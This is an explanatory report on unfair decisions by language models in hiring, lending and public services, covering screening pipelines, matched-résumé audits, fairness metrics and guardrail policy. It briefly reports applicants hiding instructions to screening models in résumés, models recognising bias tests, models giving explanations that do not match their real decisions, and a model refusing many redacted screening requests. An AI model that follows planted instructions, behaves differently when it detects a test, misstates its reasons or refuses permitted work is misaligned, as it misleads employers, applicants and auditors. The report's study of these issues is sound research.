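# Safeguards against unfair decisions by generative AI in hiring, lending and public services

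## How generative AI enters decisions about people, and what makes a decision unfair

Generative AI is software that produces text, images or other content in response to an instruction. The important kind for decisions about people is the language model, a program that learns patterns from a very large body of text and uses them to continue or answer the text it receives. Recruiters use language models to read job applications, lenders use them to assess borrowers, and public bodies use them to summarise the files of people who rely on their services. The output informs a high-stakes decision, one that gives, denies or prices something a person depends on, such as a job, a loan or a benefit.

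Such systems may treat marginalised groups unfairly, meaning people whom others have shut out of opportunities because of a shared trait such as race, disability or migrant status. A guardrail is any measure meant to prevent, detect or correct unfair decisions. The developer, which builds or sells the system, and the deployer, which uses it to decide about people, can both put guardrails in place. Legislators and courts can require either to do so.

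The role of generative AI in decisions about people is easiest to see in hiring. *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026), which draws on data from a European freelance marketplace, lists candidate evaluation, job matching, ranking and skill assessment among current uses. It describes both ad hoc use by individual recruiters and large-scale use within recruitment systems.

### One application, from upload to verdict

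In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) created an application for a backend software engineering job as part of an experiment on résumé screening. The job requires backend experience and three technical skills, including the database language SQL, and the résumé documents three years of programming and all three skills. The researchers then made weaker copies by cutting required qualifications and stronger copies by adding optional ones. They did the same for 13 other jobs, producing 210 résumés for four language models to judge.

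A model can influence a hiring decision before any résumé arrives, by turning the employer's request into a list of criteria. In *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, a review of recruitment software, Zhao and Wei (2026) give the example of a search for a senior engineer in which the employer prefers multilingual experience but doesn't require it. If the software records that preference as a requirement, it excludes people the employer would gladly have considered.

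Extraction comes next. In the set-up that *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) examines, a language model first rewrites each résumé as structured English text with fields such as role, skills and education. A separate embedding model, which turns text into lists of numbers, then ranks applicants by how closely their numbers match the job description's. If the first model drops the engineer's SQL work, the second cannot recover it. Such errors are common enough to matter. When Roy and colleagues had four models mark each qualification as present, absent or unclear, all of them reliably detected added skills, but detection of missing required skills ranged from 26% for MiniMax-M3 to 87% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

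A recruiter with several hundred applications may read only a summary of each, so the adjectives in it can affect the decision. Even if every fact in a summary is correct, its tone can favour one applicant. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) examines how an applicant's name affects the evaluative framing of résumé summaries.

The model then scores the résumé, here on a scale of 0 to 100. MiniMax-M3 gave the engineer's original résumé an average of 72.0. The average correctly fell to 59.5 when three required qualifications were removed and rose to 81.2 when three optional ones were added. Yet when asked for a yes or no, the same model shortlisted every version every time. Scores also mean different things in different models. The cutoff that best reproduced a model's own yes-or-no answers was 53 for MiniMax-M3 and 73 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so an employer that switches from one to the other and keeps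 its pass mark of 60 has changed its hiring standard, perhaps without noticing.

When a model compares applicants, the order in which they appear can affect its choice. Shown two résumés, all four models picked the stronger one more often when it came second, and Nemotron-3-Ultra and DeepSeek-V4-Pro picked it less than half the time when it came first. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested five other models on lists of four and found that the first candidate instead gained about a tenth of a rank position, an effect comparable to the largest they measured for race or gender. The favoured position evidently depends on the model and the set-up, so a deployer cannot assume which it will be.

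A model's output can look the same whether it is recommending or deciding. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026), the prompt requires "exactly one word: yes or no", and whether that word is advice or a verdict depends on what the employer does with it. A yes-or-no answer may wait for a recruiter's approval, while a checklist of skills may feed a rule that rejects people automatically. Zhao and Wei coded 40 representative works on recruitment AI and found none that established that a system could safely make the final employment decision alone.

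Last, the model may write an explanation of the decision, which the employer keeps on file or sends to the applicant. That explanation may not give the real reason for the decision. Roy and colleagues found that models' stated reasons often did not match their decisions, and *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) warns that a written rationale can justify a biased decision without revealing its cause.

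Different steps can also show different amounts of bias for the same person. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) had models produce a salary estimate, a list of suggested jobs and a written recommendation for each of 2,484 résumés, changing only cues to identity such as names, pronouns and gendered descriptions. Every model gave male versions higher salary estimates on average, but the job lists tilted only slightly towards management for men. An auditor who checked only the job lists would have missed the salary gap.

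### What an older scoring model did differently

A conventional scoring model is built for one task. It combines a fixed set of fields, such as income or missed payments, using weights that its designers fitted to past outcomes. An auditor can list the inputs and vary them one by one.

A language model takes free text as input, so it processes everything else on the page along with the qualifications, including hobbies, club memberships and phrasing. Applicants have begun to hide instructions to the screening software in their résumés, which they could not really do on a form that contains only numbers.

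The training is also general, which creates a problem that Raman, Shen and colleagues describe in *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI*. What counts as fair depends on the context, which the developer of a general-purpose model does not know. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025) compared several general models with one built for hiring and found significant demographic biases in the general ones, though the comparison predates the current generation of models.

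It is less clear how much the wording of the instruction matters. Keita and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which acceptance rates shifted across 820 versions of a prompt. But when Vohra and Ravikiran reworded their hiring instructions twice, the gap between Black and White applicants moved by no more than about 0.02 points on a five-point scale. These results are compatible, since a new phrasing can let more people through without changing which group does better, though Vohra and Ravikiran tested only two rewordings in one field. *Fair Like Us?* (2026), on how models judge the division of resources, warns that a model whose fairness depends on phrasing can shape outcomes in ways its operators never intended. Roy and colleagues put every résumé to each model 20 times because even identical wording got different replies, including at the setting meant to minimise randomness.

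Finally, an outside developer can replace the model. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Vohra and Ravikiran gave the same prompt to fourteen models released between May 2023 and April 2026, and they report that the direction of bias reversed between the older and newer models. A deployer's test result therefore applies only to the version tested.

### How unfairness gets in

Training data is the most familiar source of unfairness. Raman and colleagues give the example of melanoma-detection software that is more accurate on lighter skin because its training images over-represent lighter-skinned patients. Language models learn from text, so the equivalent problem is a skewed association, such as one between a pronoun and an occupation.

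Proxies are harder to remove. A proxy is a neutral detail that reveals or stands in for a protected trait, such as race or sex, on which the law forbids discrimination. Ezzell (2025), in *Potential Harms and Mitigation Practices for Automated Decision-making and Generative AI*, describes an employer that filters applicants by distance from work and so excludes people of colour. Free text can contain many more proxies. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Beyond the Name*, wrote 620 résumés without names, all listing English as the only language, that differed only in a passage about community activities and interests. Nine models had to guess the applicant's background from five groups or decline to answer. They identified the intended group about 76% of the time overall and every time when the cues were explicit. With the faintest cues, the rate ranged from 9% to 69% depending on the model. Deleting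 the name field therefore does not make an application anonymous. But the same models' suitability scores hardly changed, with a common difference between minority and Anglo applicants of less than 0.13 points out of 100. An audit has to check both whether a model can infer a trait and whether the trait affects its output, because the first does not necessarily lead to the second.

Dialect can be a source of error as well as a proxy. Raman and colleagues note that speech recognition performs worse for speakers of African American Vernacular English. If a court or an employer relies on the transcript, the mistakes become part of the record. Keita and colleagues cite an experiment in which models suggested less prestigious jobs for people who wrote in African American English.

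Missing information harms people when software counts it against them. If the file doesn't show whether the engineer has permission to work in the country, the correct entry is "unknown". For this reason, Zhao and Wei recommend marking every criterion as supported, contradicted or unknown. People with few or scattered records, such as recent migrants or those who have worked informally, are presumably most at risk.

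The choice of target, which is what a model learns to predict, can make decisions unfair even when the data is accurate. Employers want to know who will do the job well but seldom have that information about everyone who applied, so designers use clicks, past applications or past hires instead, none of which measures ability. A system that learns from applications may treat people as uninterested when they didn't apply because they never saw the advertisement. Similarly, health care software that uses past medical spending to estimate illness underestimates the needs of people who received less care than they needed.

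Errors harm some people more than others, whatever their source. Suppose a benefits office's system wrongly rejects 5 people in every 100 from each of two groups. In the first group, four of the five appeal and win. In the second, where fewer people have the time, the language or the legal help to appeal, only one does. The system's error rate is the same for both groups, but 1 person in 100 in the first group is left with a wrong decision, compared with 4 in 100 in the second. Delay also does more harm to households without savings, which may miss the rent while they wait two months for a correction. Many people never appeal at all, because a rejection at the screening stage rarely indicates that software was involved.

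### Disparate treatment, disparate impact and the four-fifths rule

American discrimination law distinguishes disparate treatment from disparate impact, and the distinction is useful well beyond that law. Disparate treatment means treating a person differently because of a protected trait. Disparate impact occurs when a practice that looks neutral harms one protected group more than others, whatever the intent. A hiring tool that discards everyone born before a certain year is an example of disparate treatment, while the filter on distance from work may be an example of disparate impact.

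Disparate impact law allows some unequal results. *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (Burrows, 2026) reduces the legal question to whether a screening device measures what the job requires. A test of lifting strength may screen out more women than men and still be lawful for a job that consists of lifting. Burrows is a former chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces laws against discrimination at work.

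A matched-pair audit tests for disparate treatment by submitting applications that are identical except for a cue to group membership, usually a name, and comparing the decisions. An outcome audit tests for disparate impact by checking a system's real decisions for differences between groups. A system can pass the first audit and fail the second. For example, if a model ignores names but lowers the score for any employment gap, two matched applications with the same gap will get the same score, but mothers as a group may do worse than fathers.

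Outcome audits usually compare groups by selection rate, the share of a group's applicants who get the favourable outcome. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. If an employer shortlists 60 of 100 applicants from group A and 42 of 100 from group B, group B's impact ratio is 0.42 ÷ 0.60 = 0.70. The four-fifths rule treats a ratio below 0.80 as a warning of disparate impact, and group B would have needed 48 places on the shortlist to reach that threshold.

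The rule comes from the federal Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. The EEOC has sent the White House a proposal to rescind those guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, and National Law Review gave November 2026 as the projected date of final action.

The ratio can hide large differences in rejection rates. Selection rates of 90% and 75% give a ratio of 0.83, which passes, even though members of the second group are rejected two and a half times as often. In small samples, one or two people can decide the result. A bigger problem for a pipeline like the one above is that the ratios of successive stages multiply. If group B's ratio is 0.85 at the automated screen and 0.85 again at the interview, each stage passes on its own, but the whole process has a ratio of 0.72 and fails.

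The ratio also depends on how the auditor obtained the decisions. When Chen and Xiao made models choose one résumé from each pair, with no ties allowed, they got a selection-rate ratio of 0.39, which looks like severe discrimination. The disparity disappeared when they allowed ties. In the forced choices, the models had mostly picked whichever résumé came first.

### Why fairness measures conflict

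One reasonable idea of fairness is equal selection rates, meaning that the same share of applicants is selected from each group. Another is equal error rates, so that qualified people have the same chance of selection in either group, and so do unqualified people. When the share of applicants who are qualified differs between the groups, a decision process generally cannot satisfy both.

Suppose 60 of 100 applicants in group A are qualified, and 40 of 100 in group B. The screening model selects 80% of qualified applicants and 20% of unqualified applicants in each group.

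| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants, of 100 | 60 | 40 |
| Qualified and selected | 48 | 32 |
| Unqualified and selected | 8 | 12 |
| Selection rate | 56% | 44% |
| Share of those selected who are qualified | 86% | 73% |

The two groups have the same error rates, but the impact ratio is 44 ÷ 56 = 0.79, just below four-fifths. To select 50% of each group, the employer has to select six fewer people from A and six more from B. If all twelve are qualified, a qualified applicant's chance of selection becomes 70% in A and 95% in B. If they are unqualified, the groups instead differ in how often unqualified applicants are selected.

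If two groups differ in how many of their members are qualified, no adjustment can equalize both selection rates and error rates while keeping the model better than chance. If a share *p* of a group is qualified, and the model selects qualified people with probability *t* and unqualified people with probability *f*, the group's selection rate is *pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*. When *t* and *f* are the same in both groups, the selection rates differ by (*p*<sub>A</sub> − *p*<sub>B</sub>)(*t* − *f*), here 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. This difference is zero only if the groups are equally qualified or if *t* equals *f*, which would mean the model is no better than chance at telling qualified people from unqualified ones.

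The last row of the table covers a third idea of fairness, that selection should mean the same thing for every group. The decisions here don't meet that standard either, even though the error rates are equal.

Whether to prioritise equal selection rates or equal error rates depends largely on where the figures of 60 and 40 come from. If they reflect real differences in training, equal selection rates mean passing over qualified people in group A. But the label "qualified" usually comes from somebody's records, and if managers have underrated group B for years, equal error rates will reproduce their judgement. The figures alone don't show which situation applies, so someone has to decide how far to trust the label, and for which purpose.

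### Where guardrails act

Safeguards can be built into the model, adopted by the organisation that deploys it, or imposed by law. Those in the model work through its training data, its internal workings or its standing instructions. The organisation decides whether to ask the model for a score or a yes-or-no answer, runs audits and handles appeals. It can also carry out an impact assessment, a written study, usually made before use, of whom a system may harm and how to reduce the harm, and it can provide human review, in which a person with the authority to change the decision examines the system's output. The law can forbid a use, require an audit or a notice, or make someone pay for the damage.

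Researchers disagree about how to divide the work between developers and deployers. Fixing the model is attractive because the fix reaches every deployer at once. Raman and colleagues doubt that such fixes can be relied on heavily yet, because researchers do not understand well enough how a developer's choices lead to harm once the model is deployed. They would have developers disclose whom they supply and deployers do the rigorous testing, and they argue against requiring either to meet a fixed result, such as an 80% ratio. The findings of Roy and colleagues also support testing by deployers, since the same model behaved differently depending on the form of answer requested, which only the deployer controls. However, deployers have a reason to avoid honest testing, because it may produce evidence against them.

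Australia's experience illustrates how much of this can rest on the deployer's goodwill. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Voluntary AI Safety Standard* (2024) contains ten guardrails, which the department sets out in *The 10 guardrails*. An organisation should:

1. make named people accountable for its AI
2. manage risks
3. govern its data and protect its systems
4. test before use and monitor afterwards
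5. keep meaningful human control
6. tell people when it uses AI
7. let those affected challenge the outcome
8. share information along the supply chain
9. keep records that outsiders can check
10. consult the people concerned, with attention to inclusion and fairness

Nearly all of these apply within the deploying organisation. The third, fourth and eighth also address the model, mostly through questions to the supplier. None is legally binding, because the standard creates no new legal duties. The sixth and seventh would matter most for the engineer's application, because they would reveal that a model had read the résumé and offer a way to object. The fourth would catch an impact ratio of 0.70 only if the employer had chosen to measure it, because the standard lets each organisation set its own criteria for passing a test.

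In October 2025 the National AI Centre's *Guidance for AI Adoption* (2025) condensed the ten guardrails into six practices for developers as well as deployers. In the law firm Maddocks's list of the practices, accountability, testing and human control each keep a heading, but the right to challenge a decision no longer has its own. The government had also proposed mandatory guardrails, and *Australia launches new AI guidance*, a briefing by the law firm White & Case, concludes that the new guidance leaves their status in question.

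## Testing hiring models with matched résumés

Social scientists developed the matched-pair audit to test human employers. If a company interviews fewer Black applicants than White ones, the figures alone don't show why, because the company may have seen differences between the applications that a researcher cannot. Researchers remove that doubt by sending matched applications. In the best-known example, *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Bertrand and Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 newspaper advertisements in Boston and Chicago with nearly 5,000 fictitious résumés, usually four per job, and randomly gave each a distinctively White or Black name. Résumés with White names got callbacks 9.65% of the time and those with Black names 6.45%, an impact ratio of 0.67. The researchers estimated that a White name raised the callback rate as much as about eight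 extra years of experience would.

Most advertisements produced no difference in callbacks between White and Black applicants, mainly because 83% led to no callback for anyone. Employers favoured the White applicants in 111 cases and the Black applicants in 46. Chance alone would produce some cases of each kind, so the evidence of discrimination is the imbalance between the two numbers. Statistical tests for discrimination by language models use the same reasoning.

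Kline, Rose and Walters, in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), scaled the method up to more than 83,000 applications at 108 of the largest American companies, with four pairs for each job. Black names lowered the chance of a reply by 2.1 percentage points, from about 25%. The gap varied widely between companies, and a fifth of them accounted for nearly half of the replies that Black applicants lost. The average gender gap was close to zero because some companies favoured men and others favoured women.

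The method has limits that also apply when it is used to test software. It measures replies, not jobs or pay. It describes people with distinctive names, and some readers may miss what those names signal. Kline and colleagues add that it can miss bias that appears only at a later stage, or only among applicants who are stronger or weaker than the fictitious ones.

### Fourteen models, 24,024 pairs each

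In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, from June 2026, Gao, Jiang and Yan put language models in the employer's place and otherwise closely followed the design of Kline and colleagues. They took 6,006 real advertisements for entry-level jobs and wrote four pairs of candidates for each, for a total of 24,024 pairs. Both members of a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender. The researchers told the model that it was an HR hiring manager and asked whether to advance the candidate to a phone screen, yes or no. Each prompt included only one member of a pair.

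The oldest model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo from May 2023, gave both versions the same answer in 22,628 of 24,024 pairs. In 953 pairs only the White version got a yes, and in 443 only the Black version did. The gap is therefore (953 − 443) ÷ 24,024, or 2.12 percentage points in favour of White names.

McNemar's test asks whether chance could explain such a split. If names had no systematic effect, each of the 1,396 pairs with different answers would be like a coin toss, and about 698 would go each way. With *b* for the pairs that favour one group and *c* for the pairs that favour the other, the test statistic is

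(|*b* − *c*| − 1)² ÷ (*b* + *c*) = 509² ÷ 1,396 ≈ 185.6.

Chance alone produces a value above 3.84 only 5% of the time and above 10.83 only 0.1% of the time, so it is very unlikely to explain this result. Because the four pairs for each advertisement are not fully independent, Gao and colleagues also resampled whole advertisements, which gave a 95% interval of 1.82 to 2.43 points.

The results for all fourteen models are below. Positive gaps favour White or male names, and negative gaps favour Black or female names.

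| Model | Said yes (race test) | White minus Black, points | Pairs where only the White / only the Black version got a yes | Male minus female, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 91% | +2.12 | 953 / 443 | +1.92 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 78% | −0.14 | 871 / 904 | +0.11 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 52% | −0.16 | 428 / 467 | −0.53 |
| GPT-oss-120b | 13% | −0.16 | 1,382 / 1,421 | −0.68 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 25% | −0.35 | 1,099 / 1,183 | −5.80 |
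| Gemini-2.5-flash | 40% | −0.37 | 926 / 1,016 | −0.03 |
| Grok-4.1-fast | 58% | −0.40 | 786 / 881 | no result |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48% | −0.61 | 381 / 527 | −1.85 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 53% | −0.67 | 193 / 354 | −0.18 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46% | −0.70 | 404 / 571 | −0.41 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44% | −1.04 | 985 / 1,234 | −2.12 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 49% | −1.04 | 543 / 792 | −0.63 |
| GLM-5.1 | 65% | −1.60 | 511 / 895 | −0.67 |
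| Llama-3.1-8B | 42% | −3.01 | 1,460 / 2,183 | −0.84 |

No model after GPT-3.5-turbo significantly favoured White names. Seven of the later models clearly favoured Black names, by 0.61 to 3.01 points. The gaps for Gemini-2.5-flash and Grok-4.1-fast are no longer significant after correcting for the fourteen models tested, and the other four models' gaps are indistinguishable from zero.

These gaps are small by the standards of the four-fifths rule. Even Llama-3.1-8B has an impact ratio of about 0.93, above the rule's threshold of 0.8. Whether GPT-3.5-turbo's gap is larger than that of human employers depends on which human estimate is used. Gao and colleagues say it is larger, based on a within-employer estimate of 1.6 points, but it is about equal to the headline figure of 2.1 points from the same field experiment.

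The evidence that bias reversed between generations is also limited, because the older generation consists of one model. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) provides better evidence on the cause. It compares ten pairs of models before and after the final stage of training, when developers tune a model on examples of how it should behave. Tuning increased the advantage of women and of Black candidates roughly fivefold. This is good reason to think that developers' choices produced the bias, though probably not on purpose.

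Decisions can differ within many pairs of matched résumés even when the gap between races is near zero. GPT-oss-120b approved 13% of some 48,000 applications, or roughly 6,200. In 2,803 of those cases, nearly half, it rejected the matching application, which was identical except for the name. These differences cancelled out between the races. Many may be noise rather than a response to the name, since Gao and colleagues scored each version only once, though that makes the rejected applicants no better off. Repeating the requests, as Roy and colleagues did, would help separate the two explanations.

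### A null result and how far it reaches

In September 2026, Vohra and Ravikiran tried to explain why audits of this kind disagree. Martin Lukk had found, in a benchmark on charitable aid, that models favoured minority applicants when rating requests one at a time but penalised some of them when ranking requests side by side. If the question format can reverse the result, much of the disagreement about bias comes from differences in test design.

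Researchers sent 40,726 requests to five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, about job applications, consumer credit and emergency triage. Each field had twelve base profiles, and each profile appeared under 40 names. The models gave a rating from 1 to 5, a yes-or-no answer, or a ranking of four candidates with ties allowed.

Vohra and Ravikiran planned 36 comparisons: four demographic contrasts (Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants against White ones, and women against men) in each of three fields and three formats. At the usual 5% threshold, 36 comparisons would produce about two false alarms even if no model were biased, so they corrected for the number of tests. After the correction, none of the differences was statistically significant. In yes-or-no hiring decisions, the gap between Black and White applicants was 0.2 points, with an interval that included zero.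 On the five-point scale, Black applicants' hiring ratings were 0.047 points higher than White applicants', a difference that would have been significant if it had been the only one tested.

A null result means little unless the test could have detected a disparity. To check this, the researchers added disparities of known size to the triage rankings and looked at whether their analysis recovered them. It estimated a disparity of 0.50 as 0.48 and one of 0.25 as 0.19. For disparities of 0.10 and 0.05, the estimates were close on average but too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The analysis can therefore detect moderate disparities, but this check gives little assurance that it would detect gaps as small as those in dispute.

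An equivalence test gives a firmer answer by checking whether the data rule out a gap as large as a margin fixed in advance. For rankings the margin was 0.067 positions, the largest ranking gap in Lukk's benchmark. The first hiring sample failed the test because the data were compatible with a gap of up to 0.174, even though the estimate was near zero. Vohra and Ravikiran then added 12,000 ranked places. The new estimate was 0.008 with a standard error of 0.027, so the upper end of the 90% interval was 0.008 + 1.645 × 0.027 ≈ 0.052, inside the margin. They disclose that they decided to add the data after seeing the first estimate, which weakens the result somewhat.

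In hiring, the ranking test rules out a gap of the size Lukk reported. Such a gap could still exist in lending and triage, where the smallest gaps the test could reliably detect were 0.132 and 0.232 positions, respectively. The null result also applies only to names, not to other cues.

The yes-or-no hiring test only partly contradicts Gao and colleagues. It could detect an average gap of about half a point across its five models, which is smaller than any of the seven clear gaps in the table. But Qwen3.5-397B is the only model in both audits, and averaging its 1.04-point gap with four gaps of zero would give only 0.2 points, too small for the test to detect. The twelve résumés may also include few borderline cases, where a name is most likely to change the answer. The most likely reading is that name effects in recent models are small and depend on the model and the material.

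Vohra and Ravikiran found that first-listed candidates had an advantage of 0.094 standard deviations in the rankings. The largest demographic effect was 0.049, but the difference between the two is within the margin of error. Random ordering spreads the first-listed advantage evenly across groups, but sorting applicants by surname or application date may not.

A matched design can easily go wrong. In their test of reworded instructions, Black applicants at first appeared to score 0.32 points lower under one of the new wordings, but only because the schedule for assigning names had put Black names on weaker applications.

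### Models that recognise the test

Employers in a field experiment usually don't know that they are in one, but models can often recognize a test. Vohra and Ravikiran showed each model, in a fresh session, a request it had received earlier and asked what the request had been for. When the request contained one résumé under four names suggesting different races, the models picked "a test of fairness or demographic bias" from a list every time. When they had no list to choose from, 89% of their answers described it that way.

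The models also ranked those four candidates equal every time. They tied just as consistently, and suspected a bias test just as often, when four résumés were identical except for a hobby or a neighbourhood. Matching text makes a test easier to recognise and also justifies a tie, so the ties need not mean that the models were behaving well because they suspected a test. The result therefore cannot show whether a model is hiding a preference.

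To get usable rankings, the researchers disguised the test by varying the candidates' quality within each list and rotating the names so that every race appeared equally often at each quality level and in each position. Only 2% of unprompted answers then identified a bias test. When the model was given a list of options, 70% of answers did, but the figure was 74% for candidate lists with no racial contrast, so the options were evidently suggesting the answer.

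Single applications aroused no suspicion in the unprompted version. This is reassuring for the design of Gao and colleagues, which never put two candidates in one request, but less so for audits that force a choice between near-identical résumés. Chen and Xiao found in 41,717 comparisons that this format could create a disparity by itself. Vohra and Ravikiran always allowed ties, so their null result does not cover forced rankings.

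### Cues that a name swap misses

Keita and colleagues varied several cues together because a real application reveals identity in many ways at once. They found that models estimated salaries 1.0% to 2.8% higher for the male versions, which seems to conflict with the callback results, where most models favoured women. GPT-4o-mini, which was in both audits, helps to explain the difference. In a follow-up on 300 résumés, Keita and colleagues tested the name, title and pronouns separately from the descriptive wording. Male names and pronouns had no significant effect on GPT-4o-mini's salary estimates. Its preference for the male versions came from wording such as "technical lead" rather than "people manager". However, in three of the four models tested this way, a male name and pronouns did raise the estimate under at least one of two recruiter roles. The five models in the main audit were older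 or small, and GPT-3.5 has since been retired, so the size of the salary gaps may be different in current systems.

Roy and colleagues tested how models score résumés for Indian jobs, a setting that American audits don't cover. They compared résumés bearing surnames associated with India's Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, which are constitutionally protected groups, with résumés bearing other surnames. They found no significant overall difference in any of four models, but individual scores could still differ widely. GPT-OSS-120B gave one weakened IT résumé 55 points under the name Pooja Nadar and 78 under Pooja Duraisamy. Other pairs differed in the opposite direction, and the researchers picked these examples after seeing the results, so the examples are evidence of instability more than of caste bias.

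An audit that only swaps names can suggest that a model slightly favours Black applicants, while missing a much larger penalty for African American Vernacular English. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) asked 19 models to judge short texts. All 19 called people with distinctively Black names hireable more often than people with White names, by an average of 3 percentage points. Törnberg then rewrote short self-introductions in African American Vernacular English, keeping the content the same. All 19 models called the writers hireable less often after the change, by an average of 30 percentage points.

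Törnberg suggests that developers corrected the bias that auditors look for and left the rest, which fits the data, although the experiment did not test it. The 30-point figure is not a direct estimate for résumés, because it comes from 15 pairs of texts with many dialect features, and applicants tend to write résumés in a formal register. The result is more worrying for chat interviews, open-ended questions and transcripts of speech. Telling the model about the dialect may not help. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) reports bias against tweets in the same dialect whether models judged them singly or in pairs, and naming the dialect often made the bias worse.

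**Disability.** Wang and colleagues stated each candidate's gender, race and disability status on the résumé and had 29 models choose between candidates with different qualifications for 177 occupations. Among the 20 tuned models, women were 13% more likely to be chosen than otherwise identical men, and Black candidates were 8% more likely to be chosen than otherwise identical White candidates. Disabled candidates were 6% less likely to be chosen, though some models favored them. The gap is much larger among human employers, who gave disabled applicants 41% fewer positive responses in the field experiments that Wang and colleagues use for comparison. But tuning made models less likely to choose disabled candidates, while making them more likely to choose women and Black candidates. Wang and colleagues point to the tuning data as a possible reason. In the one model family whose data is fully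 open, safety examples that advocate equal standing were 40% rarer for disability than for race.

Declining to answer questions about disability may not protect an applicant either. Kamruzzaman and Kim (2025), in *The Impact of Disability Disclosure on Fairness and Bias*, examined these questions, which are voluntary on many application forms. Models favoured candidates who declared that they had no disability, even over equally qualified candidates who declined to answer. Employers collect the answers to support inclusion, and the simplest precaution is to keep them away from the model.

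Evidence on age is thin. Kline and colleagues found that employers replied to applicants over 40 slightly less often, by 0.6 points. The model audits have no comparable figure because Gao and colleagues gave both members of each pair the same age, and Keita and colleagues held the age band constant. This gap matters because the lawsuit against the screening-software company Workday includes claims by older workers. Graduation dates would be easy to vary.

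**Combined identities.** Averages can hide what happens to people who belong to two groups. If a model adds two points for Black women and subtracts two for Black men, an audit of race alone will find no gap. Keita and colleagues cite an experiment on about 361,000 résumés in which a GPT model gave higher scores to women and lower scores to Black men. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, found no significant interactions between race, gender and disability, so in their data the separate effects add up. The results may also depend on what the audit measures. *ABLEIST* (Phutane, Jung and colleagues, 2025) examined language rather than choices in 2,820 generated hiring scenarios that combined disability with gender, nationality and caste. Harms such as tokenism, which means valuing someone as a symbol of their group, rose sharply for disabled candidates who were also marginalised by gender or caste.

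### When the gap favours a disadvantaged group

Gao and colleagues consider a gap in either direction unfair, because a screener should treat equal applications equally. Kline and colleagues explain that American law supports this view, since an employer whose decision depends on an applicant's perceived race has engaged in disparate treatment, whatever the motive.

An employer that wants to offset discrimination later in the hiring process would do better to tackle it there than to rely on the newer tilt in models towards Black applicants. The best argument for tolerating the tilt is that if human recruiters later favour White applicants by two points, a model that favours Black applicants by one or two brings the final result closer to equality. But nobody chose or controls the size of this correction, which ranges from zero to three points depending on the model and may change with the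 next version. It also misses many of the people it might be meant to help, such as Black applicants whose names are not distinctive or whose dialect counts against them. The tilt also depends on what the model is asked. In Törnberg's experiment, the models that rated Black-named people as more hireable mostly rated them as less self-disciplined.

The tilt may also reflect an inference about ability. Someone who earned the same credentials despite greater obstacles may be the stronger candidate, and Wang and colleagues found that tuned models give more credit for the same general skills when the candidate belongs to a marginalised group. They leave open whether the inference is accurate. Even if it is, using it means judging an individual by a group average, which the law generally treats as discrimination too.

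Discrimination by human recruiters is concentrated in a minority of companies, so an applicant whom one company rejects unfairly can try another. If many employers use the same few models, an applicant may face the same bias everywhere.

### From a bare model to a product

All of these experiments tested models with prompts that the researchers wrote, not products that employers use. The difference may be slight for some employers. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* that many organisations use general-purpose models without adapting them to the task. For those organisations, an audit of the unadapted model gives a reasonable first estimate of how their system behaves.

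For other products, a matched-résumé test could understate or overstate bias. A product that deletes names before scoring will pass any test that swaps only names, even though proxies for race or sex remain elsewhere in the text. Letting the model reason before it answers can shrink a gap between groups. In an exploratory check of two models by Vohra and Ravikiran, Black applicants' advantage in hiring ratings fell from 0.075 points to 0.009 when the models reasoned first. Adding realistic detail can widen a gap. Keita and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Karvonen and Marks in which it produced gaps of up to 12 points in interview rates, in favour of Black and female candidates, despite instructions against bias.

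A matched-pair audit also does not establish whether a screener chooses good candidates. A program that accepts everyone has no gap, and one that selects at random has none on average. Castleman and colleagues point out that few studies have measured whether models choose the better candidates. Detecting disparate impact still requires an outcome audit.

Roy and colleagues recommend auditing the configured system rather than the model alone. An employer can do this by running matched applications through its own software before relying on it. Vohra and Ravikiran recommend using several question formats, planting a known disparity to check that the test can detect it, and confirming that each group's names were assigned to equally strong applications.

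## Instructing and editing a model so that it treats groups alike

An employer whose screening model favours one group can delete names and other cues to race or gender before the model reads an application, or tell the model not to discriminate. A developer can train the model further to reduce this bias. Anyone with access to the model's internals can also try to neutralise the signals that represent race or gender.

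### Removing names and other cues

Redaction changes what the model reads without changing the model itself. Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, gave five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, 60 Japanese résumés under 12 pairs of male and female names. Résumés with female names scored 0.16 points higher on a ten-point scale. When a filter replaced every name with a placeholder, the gap almost vanished in four models. This was bound to happen because only the names differed. The fifth model, GPT-4o, refused 42% of the redacted requests, so an employer should check that its model still answers after redaction.

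Real applications contain other cues, some of them grammatical. German has male and female forms of many job titles, such as *Fachmann* and *Fachfrau* for a specialist, and *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026) merges each pair into one neutral form. Other cues are useful to the employer. *Prioritize, Don't Decide* (Mohammadi, Sparla and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that sorts CVs for academic vacancies, using a text encoder rather than a generative model. The tool removes names, contact details, addresses and birth dates. It deliberately keeps the names of institutions because they help to show which applicants are relevant, and the same rule would keep the name of a historically Black college.

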